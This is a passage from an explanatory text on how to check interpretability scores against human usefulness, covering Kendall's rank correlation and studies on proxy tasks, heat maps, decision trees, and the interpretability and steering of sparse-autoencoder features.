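2. **Gather many models.** They should cover the range that people really choose from. Comparing a hopeless model with a perfect one almost guarantees a positive result, and comparing models that all score about 0.9 almost rules one out.
3. **Measure the score and the performance separately.** If the same language model judges both, its quirks can create a correlation.
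4. **Correlate the ranks.** Raw values are harder to compare. In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, a tiny rise in MIG went with a bigger gain in people's performance than a huge rise did.
5. **Hold design choices fixed.** Suppose features from a large language model are both easier to describe and better for steering than features from a small one. Pooling the two will then produce a correlation even if the score is useless for choosing among features of either model. The remedy is to compute the correlation within each group and average the results.
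6. **Report the uncertainty.** A common method is the *bootstrap*: draw a new set of models at random from the old one, allowing repeats, recompute the correlation, and do this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

For step 4, *Kendall's rank correlation*, written τ, is easy to work out by hand. Here are four imaginary models with a disentanglement score and the share of targets that people matched:

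| Model | Score | Targets matched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 35% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 70% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 60% |

Four models make six pairs. A pair agrees if the model with the higher score also has the higher performance. Models 1 and 2 disagree, as do models 3 and 4, and the other four pairs agree. With $C$ agreeing and $D$ disagreeing pairs,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D} = \frac{4-2}{6} \approx 0.33.$$

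Kendall's $\tau$ runs from −1, when the two rankings are opposite, to 1, when they are the same. If there are no ties, the model with the higher score in a random pair also performs better with probability $(1+\tau)/2$, which is two thirds here.

Tied values need a correction. If $N$ is the number of pairs, $T_s$ the number tied on score and $T_p$ the number tied on performance, then

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(N-T_s)(N-T_p)}}.$$

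Kendall's τ is usually smaller than the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. For bell-shaped data, a τ of 0.33 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.5, so the two aren't directly comparable.

Four models are also far too few to show whether a score tracks usefulness. They can be ranked in 24 orders, and 9 of these give a τ of at least 0.33, so a useless score would reach that level 37.5% of the time. It would match the order perfectly once in 24 tries. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) calculated that 25 to 30 items gave them an 80% chance of detecting an ordinary correlation of 0.5. By the same method, detecting a correlation of 0.3 takes about 85 items.

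### Which performance to compare with

Researchers disagree about what a measure should be checked against. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) judges a simplified task by whether it predicts the results of a realistic one. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI's decisions about whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The decisions were correct 75% of the time. The AI's explanations showed either four plates it had classed as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

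In the simplified task, 183 people saw the true fat content and an explanation, and predicted the AI's decision. In the realistic task, 102 people judged the meals themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, which were similar plates half the time and ingredient lists the other half.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
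| Realistic task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Realistic task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred by, simplified task | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by, realistic task | 37% | 63% |

The results of the simplified task did not suggest that showing people similar plates would help them catch the AI's mistakes. Preferences also reversed between the tasks, and on the realistic one people preferred the explanations that left them more likely to accept a wrong answer. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suspect the difference comes from effort. Predicting the AI's decision requires studying the explanation, but someone judging a meal can skip a tiring list of ingredients and accept the recommendation.

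This is good evidence that a prediction test can miss something important, but the test failed only in part. Across all the meals, accuracy on the realistic task didn't differ significantly between the two explanations either. The table implies about 74% accuracy with similar plates and 73% with ingredient lists, so the two tasks agreed on the overall comparison.

The prediction test was also weak. The true fat content was on the screen, so anyone who assumed the AI was always right would have scored 75%, more than the participants did. A test with equal numbers of right and wrong decisions, like Hase and Bansal's, might have better predicted the results of the realistic task. There were also only two kinds of explanation, so there is just one pair to compare.

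Ross and colleagues object to checking a measure against a realistic task because they consider that task a proxy too. For example, online workers paid $5 to judge photographs aren't planning their own diets. Ross and colleagues instead use models whose interpretability is known in advance, a choice supported by think-aloud studies and, where possible, disentanglement scores.

Someone designing a test needs to know whether it detects understanding, and trying it on models known to be clear or muddled can show this. It can't show whether understanding improves anyone's decisions. Someone choosing an explanation for dietitians would learn more from a realistic task, even an imperfect one, because people tend to ignore explanations, and this partly determines whether the explanations help.

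### Whether automatic scores predict what helps people

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured usefulness in the sense of predicting a model. They tested six methods that make heat maps of the pixels behind an image classifier's decision, on three practical tasks:

- **Finding a bias.** The classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass.
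- **Learning a strategy.** The classifier separated two plant families by their leaves, which lay people can't tell apart by shape.
- **Understanding failures.** The classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images without heat maps. Some groups studied with heat maps and one without. The usefulness score is the accuracy of a group that had heat maps divided by the accuracy of the group that didn't, averaged over the three rounds, so a score of 1 means that the heat maps made no difference. On the husky task, for example, people who had studied with Grad-CAM heat maps were right 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the time, compared with 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% for people without heat maps, which gives a score of 1.34.

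The analysis covers 723 people, about 30 for each condition and task. Bold marks a significant improvement.

| Heat map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
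| Uninformative control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

A method's usefulness on one task poorly predicted its usefulness on another. The six methods' results in the husky and leaf columns have a $\tau_b$ of −0.15. Six methods are too few to establish that there is no link, but no single automatic score could have ranked them well on both tasks. None of the methods helped on the fox task.

The researchers then compared these results with three automatic scores. The most common kind, *faithfulness*, measures how far the classifier's confidence falls when a program removes the pixels that the heat map marks as important. Faithfulness didn't predict usefulness, and if anything, heat maps with higher scores were slightly less useful. Simpler heat maps, meaning those that compress into smaller files, were more useful on one task but not clearly so on the others.

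The strongest correlation was with how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes look. Learning that the classifier uses a fox's ears doesn't help much if both kinds of fox have similar ears and the heat map can't show which detail matters. This could plausibly explain the correlation, but the correlation pools three tasks, and the highlighted regions were very similar for every method on the fox task. Much of the correlation could therefore reflect a difference between tasks, which makes it weaker evidence that the similarity score can pick the best method for a given task.

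These results also don't show that faithfulness is unimportant. The six methods also differ in how detailed and cluttered their heat maps are, which may hide the effect of faithfulness. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the location of the highlighted region. When it overlapped the true region by 55%, 70%, 85% and 100%, people predicted the simulated AI's labels with average accuracies of 52.5%, 54.4%, 62.5% and 69.0%, respectively.

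The order matches perfectly, so τ over the four groups is 1. Yet going from 55% to 70% correct improved people's performance by only 1.9 points, and the researchers could rule out a gain of 10 points or more. The benefit came above 70%. A rank correlation can't show such a threshold, so plotting performance against the score is also useful.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) also had people predict a model's output, but measured their speed. They trained many decision trees, kept the ones that were accurate enough, and timed machine-learning researchers working out a tree's answer from a diagram. A program used the times to choose which tree to test next. After testing about ten trees, Lage and colleagues checked how the ones people answered fastest scored on four common proxies for interpretability.

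The search ended with a tree that had the fewest nodes and the shortest paths on mushroom data, and one that used the fewest features on census data. A proxy picked in advance could therefore have worked well for one dataset and badly for the other. However, the search ran only once with people on each dataset, so some of the difference could be chance.

In simulations without people, Lage and colleagues treated one proxy for interpretability as the truth and chose models by another. The model that ranked best on the first proxy sometimes ranked very low on the second. Computing the right proxy on a small sample of inputs worked better than computing the wrong one precisely. This supports running a small test with the intended users even when an automatic score would be far more exact.

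Liedeker and colleagues found a similar dependence on the dataset, though they collected ratings, which don't test any of the three kinds of usefulness. They had 167 people rate 85 explanations of the form "the answer would change if these values were different". Several of the seven automatic metrics correlated with the ratings on the mushroom dataset, but some of these correlated in the opposite direction on the obesity dataset, and none correlated significantly on the heart disease dataset. Combining the metrics didn't help much. With only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could easily have missed moderate correlations, but it should have detected a metric that closely tracked people's ratings.

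### Interpretable features and steering

The evidence on control is mostly about SAE features, and language models or small classifiers score the results. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability with the same kind of describe-then-predict procedure that Jin and colleagues used.

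To measure control, they *steered* the models: they amplified one feature at a time while the model answered ordinary instructions. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the feature's concept ($C$), followed the instruction ($I$) and read fluently ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{I}+\frac{1}{F}}.$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the whole score 0.

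Over all 90 SAEs, τ was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.159 to 0.419. The more interpretable SAE of a pair therefore also steered better about 65% of the time, which is above the 50% expected by chance but too low to replace a steering test. The average steering scores were 0.13 to 0.17 out of 2, so most attempts must have failed. Noise in such low scores may have made the correlation look weaker than it is.

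Wang and colleagues also computed τ within groups of SAEs that shared one design choice:

| Shared choice | Groups | SAEs per group | Average τ | Lowest and highest τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 3 | 30 | 0.33 | 0.22, 0.46 |
| Architecture | 5 | 18 | 0.26 | −0.20, 0.42 |
| Sparsity | 6 | 15 | 0.17 | −0.22, 0.54 |

The link between interpretability and usefulness was fairly strong among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features at a time, but slightly negative among those with 520 or more. The interval for the average link at equal sparsity is −0.03 to 0.36, which includes zero, so interpretability may help little in choosing between equally sparse SAEs.

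Each of these groups holds only one choice fixed. The 15 SAEs with the same sparsity still come from three language models, and differences between those models could create or hide a correlation. A stricter analysis would compare the five architectures separately for each language model and sparsity level, then average the results over the 18 groups.

Many features barely affect the output, so to find features that steer well, the researchers next selected those with the largest effect on the model's confidence in its most likely next words. This at least doubled the average steering score on all three language models. After this selection, the link between interpretability and steering disappeared (τ = −0.069, interval −0.202 to 0.067).

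This second τ compares interpretability with the *percentage gain* from selection, not with the steering scores themselves. Suppose selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.10 to 0.30 and a more interpretable SAE's score from 0.20 to 0.40. The more interpretable SAE still steers better, but its gain is 100% and the other's is 200%. The interpretability score also describes the whole SAE rather than the selected features. The result shows that interpretability doesn't predict which SAEs benefit most from selection, but not whether, among features that steer well, the ones that are easier to understand steer better.

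### Disentangled features with side effects

Someone who steers a feature for positive sentiment usually wants the rest of the text to stay the same. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this kind of control in two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated sentences whose voice, tense, sentiment and subject area were known, so they could compute the three DCI scores for SAE features. They also computed a fourth score, *explicitness*, which measures how simple a predictor can be and still recover those properties.

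Disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were all high, but completeness was low. Most features carried information about only one property, but it generally took about ten features to predict a property as well as possible. These scores suggest that steering would at worst be weak, since each feature has only part of the property, and that it would leave other properties unchanged.

The researchers then took the feature that correlated best with each value of a property, such as "past tense", and set it to five times its highest normal value. They measured what changed with small classifiers on the model's last layer. The target changed as intended, but so did many unrelated properties. *Selectivity* is the size of the effect on the target divided by the total effect on the values of the other properties. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84.

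Even when selectivity is below 1, each side effect can be much smaller than the intended effect, because the total covers seven to nine other values. At a selectivity of 0.29, a typical side effect is roughly 40 to 50% as large as the intended effect. At 0.84, it is about 15% as large, which may be acceptable for some purposes.

High disentanglement therefore didn't guarantee steering without side effects. One reason may be that the score measures which inputs make a feature fire, while steering depends on what the feature does to the output. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work that found almost no overlap between the features that detect a concept and those that control it. Steering at five times the normal maximum may also have increased the side effects. Because all the SAEs scored high on disentanglement, the study can't show whether a more disentangled SAE would have fewer side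 effects.

The side effects were at least predictable. Steering two features together produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects ($R^2$ of 0.98 or more). A user who had measured each feature's effects might be able to cancel an unwanted effect by adjusting another feature.

### A benchmark built on labelled images

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses photographs that people had already labelled, either with details of birds or with the objects in everyday scenes. For each label, a program picks up to three SAE features that together fire on the pictures with that label. The *matching score* measures how closely their firing follows the label.

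The researchers then tested whether these features respond to the labelled property itself. They used an image generator to change only one thing in each photograph, such as a bird's breast from solid to spotted. The features matched to "spotted" should start firing and those matched to "solid" should stop. If the "spotted" features start in 60% of the pairs of original and edited photographs, the "solid" features stop in 50%, and none change in the opposite direction, the *perturbation score* is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 out of a possible 2. In the everyday scenes, the edits only removed objects, so the maximum is 1.

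The perturbation score comes closest to measuring usefulness for prediction. If it is high, someone who knows a feature's label should be able to predict how the feature will react to a changed picture. But nobody in the study made such predictions, and the study didn't test whether changing a feature would control anything.

The benchmark tests scores by computing them for an SAE with random, untrained weights, a check that any proposed score should have to pass. The matching score was clearly lower than for trained SAEs, and the perturbation score fell to nearly zero. Of three existing scores, one hardly changed, another hardly changed on the birds, and the third was higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones.

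The two new scores didn't always agree. Across SAEs of four types and six sizes, those that matched the labels better also tended to respond better to edits on the bird pictures. On the everyday scenes, the correlation between the two scores was near zero or negative, depending on the matching method. Larger SAEs tended to match the labels better on these scenes, but beyond a certain size most types responded less well to the edits.

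Even on the birds, the overall correlation did not hold for the TopK SAE. Its matching score kept rising up to 2,048 features, while its perturbation score peaked early and then fell sharply. A researcher who trusted the overall correlation and chose the size of a TopK SAE by its matching score would have picked one that was too large.
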